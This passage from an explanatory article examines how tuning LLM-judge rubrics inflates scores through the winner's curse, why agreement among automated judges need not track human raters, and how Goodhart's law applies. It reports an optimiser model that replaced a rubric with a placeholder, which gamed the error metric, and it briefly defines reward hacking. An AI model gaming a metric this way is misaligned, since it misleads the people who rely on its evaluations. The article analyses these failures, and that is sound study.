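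But a quarter or more of the transfers brought no improvement, and few were as good as tuning on the new question directly. Only 3% of transfers matched or beat direct tuning with the one-sentence start, compared with 16% with the one-paragraph start and 27% with the five-step start. Wang and colleagues see a trade-off. A loose starting point lets the program fit one question closely, which gives good results on that question but makes the instructions harder to reuse. A detailed starting point limits what the program can change, so its changes are easier to reuse on other questions.

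Checking a rubric on one set of items is therefore only limited evidence of how it will perform on another. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that rubric edits can preserve a judge's accuracy on a test set but still shift its verdicts on other kinds of items.

### Tuning a judge of computer code

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports less success with a judge that rated source code from 1 to 5. The most striking failure came in an early prototype, when the model meant to improve the rubric replaced all of it with a placeholder. With no criteria left, the judge wrote loose prose without scores in the expected format, and the software reading its output filled in a 3 for each missing score.

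The mean absolute error then fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The program selected the empty rubric, and only a human check uncovered the mistake. The apparent improvement depended on the choice of statistic as well as the faulty software, since a constant 3 has a kappa of 0.

Wahi later tried to bring the judge's scores closer to reference labels for 54 directories of code. Senior engineers rated 15 of the directories and settled their disagreements by discussion. Wahi then tuned a language model until its ratings were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39. For most of the directories, agreeing with the reference label therefore means agreeing with another model, which Wahi acknowledges is a real weakness.

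Over six rounds, Wahi changed the judge's prompt and measured the results on all 54 directories. The table converts the paper's percentages into counts of exact matches.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to curb generous scores | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limit on the score if server code leaks memory | 25 | 0.69 |
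| 4 | Step-by-step verification added | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limit on the score for similar faults in user-interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Judge gives its reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Rewording the rubric in rounds 2 to 5 produced no measurable improvement. In round 6, Wahi kept the rubric's wording but had the judge explain its reasons before giving the score instead of after. A language model generates text in order, so any reasoning it writes after the score can only justify that score. Wahi concludes that rewording a rubric reaches a limit, and that constraints on the form of the output work better.

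There is little evidence for this. The best round had five more matches than the one before it and three more than the original. Repeating an unchanged test usually changed Wahi's results by no more than one case, so the gain may be more than random variation between runs, but it could still be specific to these 54 directories. All the models came from one family. Both Wang and colleagues and Chu and colleagues got large gains from rewording alone, with many more human-scored answers, so any limit probably depends on the task and the data.

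A prompt can also score much better on the items used to tune it than on others. Wahi tuned the judge on 15 directories, where it matched 80% of the human labels exactly (12 of 15), but the same prompt matched only 51.9% of the labels in the full set (28 of 54). If the 15 tuning directories are the ones the engineers rated, as the paper's description suggests, the judge matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

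Part of this gap may come from overfitting the prompt to details of the 15 directories. The labels also changed from engineers' ratings to a model's, so tuning the judge to agree with engineers could have lowered its agreement with the model. These data can't separate the two explanations. Luck may also have contributed, because the best of several prompts on 15 items is likely to be one that happened to do well on those items.

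### Why the winner looks better than it is

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose the team compares ten rubrics that are equally good, and with each of them the judge matches the correct label 52% of the time. There is nothing to gain by choosing between them. On a tuning set of 15 items, however, their scores will differ by chance. The standard deviation of one rubric's score is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 15) ≈ 0.13

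or 13 percentage points. If the rubrics err independently, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate. That is 0.13 × 1.54 ≈ 0.20, so the winner will seem to match about 72% of the time, which is 20 points too good.

In this example, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the ten rubrics matches 12 or more of the 15 labels, as Wahi's prompt did, compared with under 3% for a single rubric chosen in advance. Trying more rubrics makes the problem worse. The best of 100 would seem to match about 83% of the time, though it would be no better than the rest.

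Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It arises whenever researchers use the same labelled data to choose between alternatives and to report how well the chosen one performs. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it can happen without training the model. A score on held-out items doesn't have this bias.

Real rubrics' scores are inflated less than this, because the rubrics share errors. Ten rewrites of one rubric, all applied by the same model, will tend to succeed on the same easy items and fail on the same hard ones. If the tuning set happens to contain many easy items, all ten scores rise together and no rubric gains an advantage. Choosing the highest score can only pick out luck particular to one rubric. If the errors of any two rubrics correlate at r, this luck accounts for a share 1 − r of the variance,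 so the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r).

The next table shows this for the best of ten equally good rubrics, each with a true match rate of 52%. The figures are approximate because they are calculated as if the scores followed a normal curve.

| Items used to choose | Independent errors | Errors correlate at 0.5 | Errors correlate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 points | 14 points | 9 points |
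| 50 | 11 points | 8 points | 5 points |
| 250 | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measures how similar real candidates are, in this case image-recognition models. Other researchers had already found that years of competition on the same test images had caused little overfitting. Across pairs drawn from 66 models, the two models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. That corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the 20 points in the example to about 12. The paper also proves that researchers can safely test more models on the same data when the models are similar.

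After a prompt is rewritten, a model still seems to get most of the same items right and wrong. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. A rewrite typically turned a right answer wrong, or a wrong answer right, on 3% to 20% of items.

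### How large is the inflation in practice?

Hu and Tang measured the inflation by testing the chosen instructions on 600 held-out items. In their preregistered main experiment, the model proposed four rewrites per round, and the program reused the same selection items throughout. With 16 selection items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the held-out items. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. These tasks have definite answers, unlike most rubric scoring, but the selection step works the same way.

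Reusing the same items lets luck build up over several rounds, because the program compares each new version of the rubric with a current winner that may have won partly by luck. With 16 items, inflation grew over the early rounds and then settled at about 14 points. A lucky winner is also harder to replace, so the program might reject real improvements, though Hu and Tang found no clear evidence that this did much harm.

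Most of the real progress came from the first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction. Only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task. A larger selection set led to better final instructions for sorting questions, and the smallest model's gain on held-out items rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. It made no clear difference for the mathematics problems.

An inflated score can accompany a real gain, as Hu and Tang's tests of GEPA show. When GEPA started from a simple instruction for sorting questions and used 16 validation items, its validation score rose by 38.8 points and its accuracy on held-out items rose by 19.2. When they restarted GEPA from its own best instructions, validation scores rose by 25 points both for sorting questions by type and for sorting bank queries, but held-out accuracy rose by 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively. With 256 validation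 items, validation scores rose by only 3.0 and 3.7 points, and held-out accuracy by 0.8 and 1.9.

A team that starts with a carefully written rubric and a few dozen human-scored essays faces the same danger. The rubric may have little room for improvement, but the program will nearly always find a version that seems better.

Randomness in the judge also makes it harder to tell whether an edit helped. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers worked with an AI agent to revise a judge's prompt about 50 times, and kappa with human reviewers rose from 0.37 to 0.55. But rerunning the same prompt could change kappa by about 0.13, so they tested one edit at a time and ignored small changes in kappa. They also read the judge's reasoning and rejected edits that had produced the right score for the wrong reason.

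## Does getting automated judges to agree bring them closer to people?

A team that has no human scores to tune a rubric against can still run several automated judges on the same essays and see where they disagree. If five models give different results on the same clause of the rubric, the clause may be ambiguous. Clarifying it can bring the judges closer to each other, but the most direct test so far found no sign that this also brought them closer to people.

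### Disagreement as a sign of an unclear rubric

The idea comes from work with human raters, who often meet to discuss the items they scored differently and then revise their instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends that researchers do the same for language models, reviewing the cases where the models disagree and refining the codebook, a written guide for labelling text, until clearer instructions no longer settle any disagreements. It recommends first excluding models that agree with people much less than people agree with one another, because those models may disagree because they lack ability rather than because the wording is unclear.

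In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models checked 5,000 chatbot responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5% and o3 to 35.5%. Their agreement was only 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters. The researchers read the disputed cases and found that most came from different interpretations of the document rather than carelessness. For instance, it was unclear whether deliberately giving only some of the facts breaks the rule about being factual.

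A judge that has to give a score can't leave the meaning of a term open. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model must settle on one meaning of a term such as "legitimate viewpoints", even though political traditions understand it differently. The ambiguity shows up in the scores if several judges settle on different meanings, but not if they all settle on the same one.

Suppose the exam board's team wants to find the disputed clauses, so it asks five judges whether each essay satisfies each clause. Five judges form ten pairs. If four judges pass an essay on a clause and one fails it, four of the ten pairs disagree, and if the judges split three to two, six pairs disagree. For each clause, the team averages the share of disagreeing pairs over all the essays, then rewrites the clauses with the highest averages.

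### Rewriting the disputed clauses

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim tested this procedure on three datasets that already had human scores. SummEval has news summaries that experts rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. HealthBench has doctors' verdicts on whether chatbots' medical replies meet a criterion. USR has conversational chatbot replies that people rated for six qualities. The five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

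The rubrics had 75 clauses in total. The judges first scored a fifth of the items, and the researchers used those scores to pick the 23 most disputed clauses, taking no more than half of the clauses for any one quality. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote each of these clauses once, after reading the items the judges had disagreed on and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it also read examples that all five judges had passed or all five had failed. None of these steps used human scores.

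The judges then scored the remaining items with six versions of each rubric:

- **Original:** the instructions that came with the dataset.
- **Published method:** an existing prompt for automated judges.
- **General rewrite:** Opus rewrote the rubric without knowing where the judges disagreed.
- **List:** the original rubric, split into separate clauses.
- **Disputed clauses rewritten:** the list with the 23 chosen clauses clarified.
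- **Other clauses rewritten:** the list with 23 randomly drawn clauses clarified instead, by the same method.

The last version is the control. Many edits to a rubric raise agreement, so a gain from rewriting disputed clauses wouldn't alone show that the choice of clauses mattered. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before scoring the evaluation items, though they recorded them in their own version-control system rather than a public registry. They also decided that a change in Krippendorff's alpha would count only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. After recording the plan but before the main scoring began, they changed some settings; for example, they replaced a judge that had failed a format check.

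The table shows the results after they rewrote the disputed clauses, with 95% intervals in brackets. Agreement with people is Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and a rank correlation for USR.

| Change in | SummEval | HealthBench | USR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha among judges, compared with original | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) |
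| Alpha among judges, compared with control | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |
| Agreement with people, compared with original | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |
| Agreement with people, compared with control | −0.022 (−0.043 to 0.000) | −0.007 (−0.027 to 0.013) | −0.012 (−0.025 to 0.001) |

On SummEval, the judges clearly agreed more with one another, and the choice of clauses mattered, because rewriting other clauses had almost no effect on alpha. The judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably change. Neither of the other two datasets met the criteria. On HealthBench, the edits affected only 15% of the verdicts, which would dilute any effect. Agreement with doctors fell there, but the drop was not significant after Han and Kim corrected for nine comparisons. USR is small, and the judges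 already agreed well on several of its qualities.

Agreement with people was lower than in the control on all three datasets. The interval for each difference includes zero, though barely on SummEval, so this is at most a hint that the edits that help judges agree with each other are the wrong ones for matching people. The control clauses also came with examples more often (16 of 23, compared with 12 of 23 disputed clauses), which could explain some of the difference.

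### What the null result shows

In Han and Kim's SummEval result, the interval for the change in agreement with experts runs from −0.037 to 0.021. The data fit a small gain, no change or a somewhat larger loss, but count against a gain in tau of much more than 0.02. This is not evidence that agreement stayed the same. Showing that a change is too small to matter takes an equivalence test, which Han and Kim did not run.

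The list format may have reduced the final agreement with the experts. Splitting the original rubric into a list lowered tau with the experts from 0.501 to 0.480. Rewriting the disputed clauses in that list raised it to 0.494, and rewriting the control clauses raised it to 0.516. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the rewriting itself may have helped a little.

The main comparison also uses the average of the five judges' scores, which can hide an improvement in individual judges. If one judge gives a summary a 2 and another gives it a 4, and a clearer clause leads both to give it a 3, their average is still 3. The average matches the experts exactly as well as before, while a typical single judge matches them slightly better. Suppose the average of five equally good judges correlates with people at 0.50. If the correlation between judges rises from 0.58 to 0.65 and the average's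 correlation with people stays at 0.50, each judge's correlation with people rises from about 0.41 to 0.42.

Han and Kim's explanation is that an editor without human labels can't know which reading of the rubric the human raters had in mind. Suppose the exam board's rubric asks whether an essay "uses paragraphs effectively". Some judges check only that there are paragraph breaks, while others check that each paragraph develops one idea. The teachers meant the second reading, but the editor writes the first into the rubric. All five judges then check only for paragraph breaks and agree almost perfectly with each other, even though the teachers were scoring something else.

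Two features of the experiment make this more likely. The editor and three of the judges were Claude models, so the editor may have favoured a reading those judges already shared. All the judges also agreed on the examples, so the examples could only reinforce the panel's existing reading.

Some disagreements have nothing to do with what people meant. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply does not ask the user for more information. In a trial before the main experiment, two judges passed a reply that contained only questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply should fail, then recorded the criterion as met. An editor could fix a criterion like this without human labels because the correct verdict is obvious.

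For disagreements about meaning, Han and Kim suggest using the judges to find the disputed clauses and a few human labels to settle them. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tried something similar with transcripts of tutoring sessions. Six models labelled 6,595 remarks using an early codebook. Experts then labelled some of the remarks the models disagreed on most and explained their choices, and a model used the labels and explanations to revise the codebook. Models using the revised codebook matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a codebook that experts had refined over six months. Two automatic optimisers that had no human labels produced codebooks that did worse than the unrevised one.

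### Three agreement figures

Judges can also agree because they share a view of quality that people don't hold. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in 42 judges (15 language models and 27 variants trained or prompted to judge better). The clearest results come from five of the models, which scored 1,182 chatbot answers about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people also scored each answer.

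Of the three rubrics, task quality measures whether the answer does what the question required, which a rater can largely check. Mukherjee and colleagues class the other two as subjective: linguistic acceptability measures whether the answer would sound natural to a native speaker, and the hallucinations rubric measures whether it contains unsupported claims. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

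| Rubric | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another as much as the people did, but a judge and a person agreed only 58% as well as two people did. A team that looked only at the first two columns would miss this gap and might conclude that it could replace the people. Judge-person agreement was 66% of the agreement between people for hallucinations and 88% for task quality, so the gap was much smaller where the answer was easier to check.

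All these correlations are low partly because individual raters are inconsistent. A standard correction for this, which dates from the early days of mental testing, divides the judge–person correlation by the square root of the other two multiplied together. For linguistic acceptability, this gives

0.207 / √(0.356 × 0.357) ≈ 0.58

This estimates how closely the average score from a very large panel of such judges would correlate with the average score from a very large panel of such people. If both groups' scores reflected the same standard of quality and differed only by independent noise, the correlation would be 1. The estimate is about 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality.

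A second set of data, on answers to medical questions, shows a wider gap. When judges chose the better of two answers, the average kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. Mukherjee and colleagues illustrate what the judges may be missing with a few hand-picked questions, which can suggest an explanation but not establish it. In one, a parent asks which hospital department should stitch a child's cut forehead to avoid a large scar. The model focused on finding a plastic surgeon, whereas people also cared about whether the family could reach and afford one.

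### Comparing judges and people fairly

To find out whether a judge is as good as another person, researchers need to compare both with the same set of scores. On task quality, the five judges' scores correlated at 0.519 with the average of the three people's scores, while two people's scores correlated with each other at only 0.474. The judges seem to have done better than a person would, although the first figure is a comparison with an average of three people and the second is a comparison with one person.

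The comparison is unfair because an average is easier to match than a single person's scores. When researchers average several people, each person's quirks partly cancel out. If a judge correlates at r with a single person, and people correlate at h with one another, the judge's correlation with the average of k people is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)h))

For task quality, that is 0.418 × √(3 / 1.948) ≈ 0.519, the figure Mukherjee and colleagues report. Averaging accounts for all of the judges' apparent lead.

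Their solution, the matched reference, holds out one person and averages the scores of the other two. They compare both the held-out person and each judge with that average, and repeat this for each person. The held-out person's result is the human floor. On task quality, a typical judge correlates with the two-person average at about 0.49, and a held-out person at 0.55. The gap is much wider on linguistic acceptability (0.25 against 0.43) and hallucinations (0.29 against 0.44). The paper reports these results as angles, and the correlations here are their cosines.

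In some other data, judges come closer to matching people's agreement with one another. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that judges agreed more with one another than with people. But on four of their six datasets with several human raters per item, the average judge matched the human label better than a held-out rater matched the others. On ratings of single turns in a conversation, for example, quadratic weighted kappa was 0.39 for judges and 0.36 for people. The judges had a slightly easier target, because the human label averages one more person's score than the held-out rater's target does. On learner essays, the judges did much worse than people, at 0.18 against 0.50. Judges that agree closely with one another may therefore do about as well as a person or much worse.

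### Why larger panels stop improving

Averaging more judges cancels errors that only one judge makes but keeps errors that all of them share. If the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ, a panel of n judges carries about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Hossain and colleagues estimate that their ten judges, with an average error correlation of 0.21, are equivalent to roughly 3.5 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 1/0.21, or about five. Kohli's nine judges had more strongly correlated errors and were equivalent to only about two independent judges, and the best single judge did better than the whole panel.

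Mukherjee and colleagues measured this effect by averaging the scores of their five judges in every combination. The table shows the correlation with the two-person average, again converted from angles.

| Rubric | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | Unlimited judges (extrapolated) | Held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
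| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Two judges are enough to pass the human floor on task quality, but all five together fall short of it on the other two rubrics. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of such judges would reach it on those rubrics.

The measurements for up to five judges are solid, but the claim about unlimited panels is less certain. It depends on each extra judge adding about 0.6 times as much as the one before, whereas the gains from averaging equally correlated judges shrink more slowly. The standard formula divides the single judge's correlation by the square root of the correlation between judges, which gives limits of about 0.42 for linguistic acceptability and 0.49 for hallucinations. A very large panel might therefore roughly match one person on linguistic acceptability and do better than one person on hallucinations.

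But matching one person is a low standard for an unlimited panel of automated judges. By the same formula, a very large panel of people would correlate at about 0.72 and 0.73 with the two-person average. Adding automated judges brings their average closer to what their scores have in common, which only partly resembles what people's scores have in common.

### Training that spreads the scores out

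Mukherjee and colleagues also trained judges on human ratings of the medical answers. Untrained judges tended to give nearly every answer a similar score. Before training, the standard deviation of the three models' scores was on average about 0.32 times that of the human scores. After training on human ratings and preferences, it was 1.08 times, so the judges' scores varied about as much as people's did.

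Using more of the scale doesn't by itself make a judge agree more with others about which answers are good. If a judge's scores of 3, 4 and 5 become 1, 4 and 7, its ranking of the answers and its correlation with anyone else's scores stay the same. The angle between the judges' scores and people's stayed at 87–88 degrees through every stage of training, where 90 degrees would mean no relationship. At most 3.5% of the change in each judge's scores was in the direction of the human scores. For two of the three models, between 17% and 30% of the change was a stretching of the original scores, and most of the rest followed neither pattern.

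Training did, however, slightly raise the average correlation with people, from 0.081 to 0.132. The reported angle can stay nearly fixed while ordinary agreement improves because it describes the worst-matched combination of scores across four rubrics. For one model, Sarvam-M, the correlation was 0.106 for the original and 0.184 for a trained version with human-rated examples added to its prompt. Agreement was still weak after these gains.

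The study has other limits. Only one of its rubrics has a checkable answer, so something other than checkability could explain why judges did better on it. The gap between judge–judge and judge–person agreement ranged from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. The medical data had no human floor, because the published ratings don't identify individual raters. Mukherjee and colleagues can't tell whether the models overlook what people care about or notice it and give it less weight, and errors in the human labels may also contribute to the gap.

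### Agreement about surface features

Polish is one possible source of the judges' shared view. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score texts by 32 models on 100 writing tasks. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.99) but agreed less about individual texts (an average correlation of 0.72).

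One of the texts was an investor pitch for a company in China that would sell tutoring to schoolchildren. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, praising its format and professional tone. Neither accounted for China's 2021 ban on such businesses. Song and colleagues then had each judge list relevant knowledge and its possible biases, write its own rubric and score the pitch again. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9. The judges agreed less because two of them had identified a serious flaw.

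With this method, the average correlation between judges fell from 0.643 to 0.426 on texts by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.667 to 0.529 on texts by Qwen3-235B. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the original agreement was based on surface features such as formatting and fluency.

Another explanation is that each judge had written its own rubric, so the judges were no longer scoring the same things. In a follow-up test, judges with entirely separate rubrics correlated at 0.22 and 0.25 on the two models' texts. When they all used the same five headings, such as content and style, but still wrote their own criteria, the correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.70. Song and colleagues calculate that the shared headings account for 62% of the agreement. This shows that a common rubric can produce much of the agreement between judges, but it weakens the case that knowledge caused the drop.

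The results by subject are also hard to reconcile with the overall fall in agreement. Agreement rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, and the largest reported fall was 0.06, in literature. The study had no human scores, so it can't show which method was more accurate. The pitch is a convincing example of judges agreeing for a bad reason, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

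*Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) suggests a similar explanation for a smaller effect. Refining the rating instructions raised the average intraclass correlation among model raters from 0.580 to 0.621, but sometimes lowered their agreement on subjective questions, such as how engaging a short story is. The researchers suspect that the original instructions had encouraged a shared bias. If so, judges could improve while agreeing less with each other, just as they could agree more on SummEval without improving.

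### Removing disputed items instead of rewriting them

Removing the items on which judges disagreed, instead of rewriting them, gave a more encouraging result. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on JudgmentBench, a collection of legal tasks with human labels. Kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human labels rose from 0.604 to 0.743.

For each rubric item, the method counts the pieces of work on which every judge gives the same verdict. The item's score is that count plus 1, divided by the total number of pieces plus 2. If all the judges agree on 17 of 20 reports, the item scores 18/22, or about 0.82. The strictest setting keeps items that score at least 0.80. With a looser cut-off of 0.50, kappa was 0.661.

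An earlier method kept only items on which the judges never disagreed, which discards too many items. Suppose each of three judges is wrong 4.5% of the time, independently of the others. Even if every item were equally clear, all three would agree across ten reports on only about a quarter of the items.

An editor who rewrites an ambiguous item has to choose a reading, and may choose the wrong one. Removing the item avoids that choice, but it also changes which items count toward the judges' agreement with people. Suppose the judges match people 95% of the time on six items of a ten-item rubric and 60% of the time on the other four, so overall agreement is 81%. If the judges disagree with one another mostly on those four, filtering out the items they disagree on raises their agreement with people to 95%, even though no verdict has changed.

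The JudgmentBench figures measure agreement in this way, on the items that remain. Han and Kim used a harder test, comparing their judges with the same human scores before and after editing. Both results can be right, because judges can match people least on the items where they disagree with each other, even if an editor without labels fails to improve that match.

In the legal data, how much the judges agreed with each other on an item correlated only weakly (0.127) with how well they matched people on it. The correlation was above 0.55 on two sets of finance tasks, but the reference labels there came from a language model. JudgmentBench's panel also mixed people and models, so human verdicts may have influenced which items were kept.

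A filter based on agreement can't detect a mistake that all the judges make. On JudgmentBench, the models marked between 55.6% and 62.9% of items "yes", compared with 47.1% in the human labels, and filtering did not fully remove this leniency. Filtering can also narrow what the rubric measures. If an exam board's automated judges agree about spelling but not about the quality of the argument, the filter would keep the spelling items and drop the ones about the argument. The judges would then match the teachers well on every remaining item, but their total could be further from the teachers' overall marks.

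## Is this Goodhart's law, and do other measures separate in the same way?

This is partly Goodhart's law. A team that keeps whichever rubric scores best on a few essays is partly selecting for luck, and most modern accounts of the law include that. But the law originally described people changing their behaviour once a measure matters to them, whereas here the team edits the rubric while the exam board's essays stay the same. The classic pattern appears when developers train a language model to earn high rubric scores, because the model's answers then change to suit the rubric.

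### Money, test scores and audits

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns real regularities, not spurious correlations, but that these regularities depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

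At about the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples is an experimental school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions that would be on the final test.

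The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She adapted it from Keith Hoskin in *Improving ratings*, a 1997 article about audits of British universities. She also applied it to exams, where results become less useful for distinguishing between students as people come to expect good ones.

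In all these cases, someone responds to the measure.

### Four variants, applied to a rubric

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses a broader definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs whenever optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, whether or not anyone responds. The paper distinguishes four variants. To apply them to rubric editing, we can treat each version of the rubric as a candidate. The proxy is how well the judge's scores under that version match the tuning scores, and the goal is how well the judge's scores measure essay quality.

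The regressional variant is selection on noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, the candidates with the highest proxy values tend to have both a high goal value and a random error in their favor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest players usually aren't the best. This variant applies fully to rubric editing and inflates the winning rubric's score on a small tuning set. Manheim and Garrabrant say it affects every inexact measure.

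In the extremal variant, selection pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Tighter rubric definitions may help a judge up to a point, but a program that keeps tightening them can push the rubric outside its ordinary range and turn a judgement about a student's "critical stance" into a count of key elements. This variant also needs only selection, so it can occur when the essays stay fixed.

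The causal variant arises when someone's intervention changes the relationship. Suppose students' scores on two tests are correlated, partly because some students are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, the students will differ less in that skill, and the two sets of scores will probably correlate less. Similarly, removing a judge's bias towards long essays will probably lower its agreement with the teachers if they share that bias.

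Manheim and Garrabrant also describe "metric manipulation", in which a teacher simply changes the grades. Of their cases, this is the closest to editing a rubric. It fits the prototype that replaced its rubric with a placeholder and scored everything 3. It doesn't fit most rubric edits, because the judge's scores still depend on the essays and may depend on their quality more than before.

The adversarial variant needs another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly untrue) story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Nobody can adapt to a rubric in this way if the essays are already written, but students who see the rubric can write next year's essays to suit it.

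### Does the name fit?

There is a reasonable case for calling this Goodhart's law. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that overfitting can be seen as a special case of the law, in which the proxy is the score on a limited sample. A rubric that agrees with the rater far better on its 15 tuning items than on new ones is then an ordinary example. The name is also a reminder to test a tuned rubric on something other than the number used to tune it.

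One objection to calling this Goodhart's law is that the essays and their writers haven't changed, so the conditions Steele describes still hold. Another, which seems more serious, is that the law is about measures getting worse, whereas two raters can agree less because one of them improved, as when the judge stops rewarding length and the teachers don't. The name would suggest that someone should undo the edit.

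Most of the rubric edits raised agreement with people, which doesn't look much like a collapse either. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories don't match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed, and that wide use may have left the term ambiguous.

The term "Goodhart's law" fits best when a tuned score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Researchers have narrower terms for the worst form of this. *RubricArmor* (2026), which concerns rubrics for training language models, defines reward hacking as a case where raising an imperfect proxy lowers the true objective. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this overoptimisation and describes it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law. A fall in agreement between two raters isn't enough to establish either the general pattern or its extreme form.

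### Two measures with a shared cause

The same arithmetic applies whether a team is choosing rubrics or training a model. Suppose the exam board's team writes many versions of its rubric and checks each against two groups, the organisation experts and the teachers. Clearer wording improves the match with both. Each match also has a part of its own:

match with experts = clarity + fit to the experts' habits

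match with teachers = clarity + fit to the teachers' habits

If the three parts vary independently across versions, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, the two matches correlate at 0.5. A version that does well with one group then usually does fairly well with the other.

Now the team chooses a version using only the experts' scores. Gao and colleagues give the formula for this case. The expected gain in the shared part is the gain in the proxy multiplied by

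Var(shared) / (Var(shared) + Var(unshared)) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

A version that is 2 points above average with the experts will therefore be about 1 point clearer than average and 1 point better suited to the experts' habits. It will be only 1 point above average with the teachers. The correlation between the two measures is also weaker among the best candidates, at about 0.23 in the 10% of versions that match the experts best.

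The match with the teachers still rises. Gao and colleagues point out that if selection on this kind of noise were the only problem, the true score would keep increasing with the proxy. That result depends on the distribution of the errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation of the proxy is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the form depends on how often the proxy and the goal differ by an extreme amount.

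The second measure can also fall once no shared improvement is left to make. A rubric can only get so clear, and after that the team can improve the match with the experts only by fitting their habits. Suppose those habits conflict with the teachers' habits, so that each point gained by fitting the experts lowers agreement with the teachers by half a point. The table shows three rounds of edits.

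| Round | Gain in clarity | Gain in fit to the experts' habits | Total gain with experts | Total gain with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 1.5 |

Agreement with the experts improves every round, while agreement with the teachers rises, stalls and then falls. This can happen without anyone cheating, and a team that looked only at the experts' scores would see steady progress. The numbers are invented, but studies of trained models have found curves with this shape.

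### Reward models

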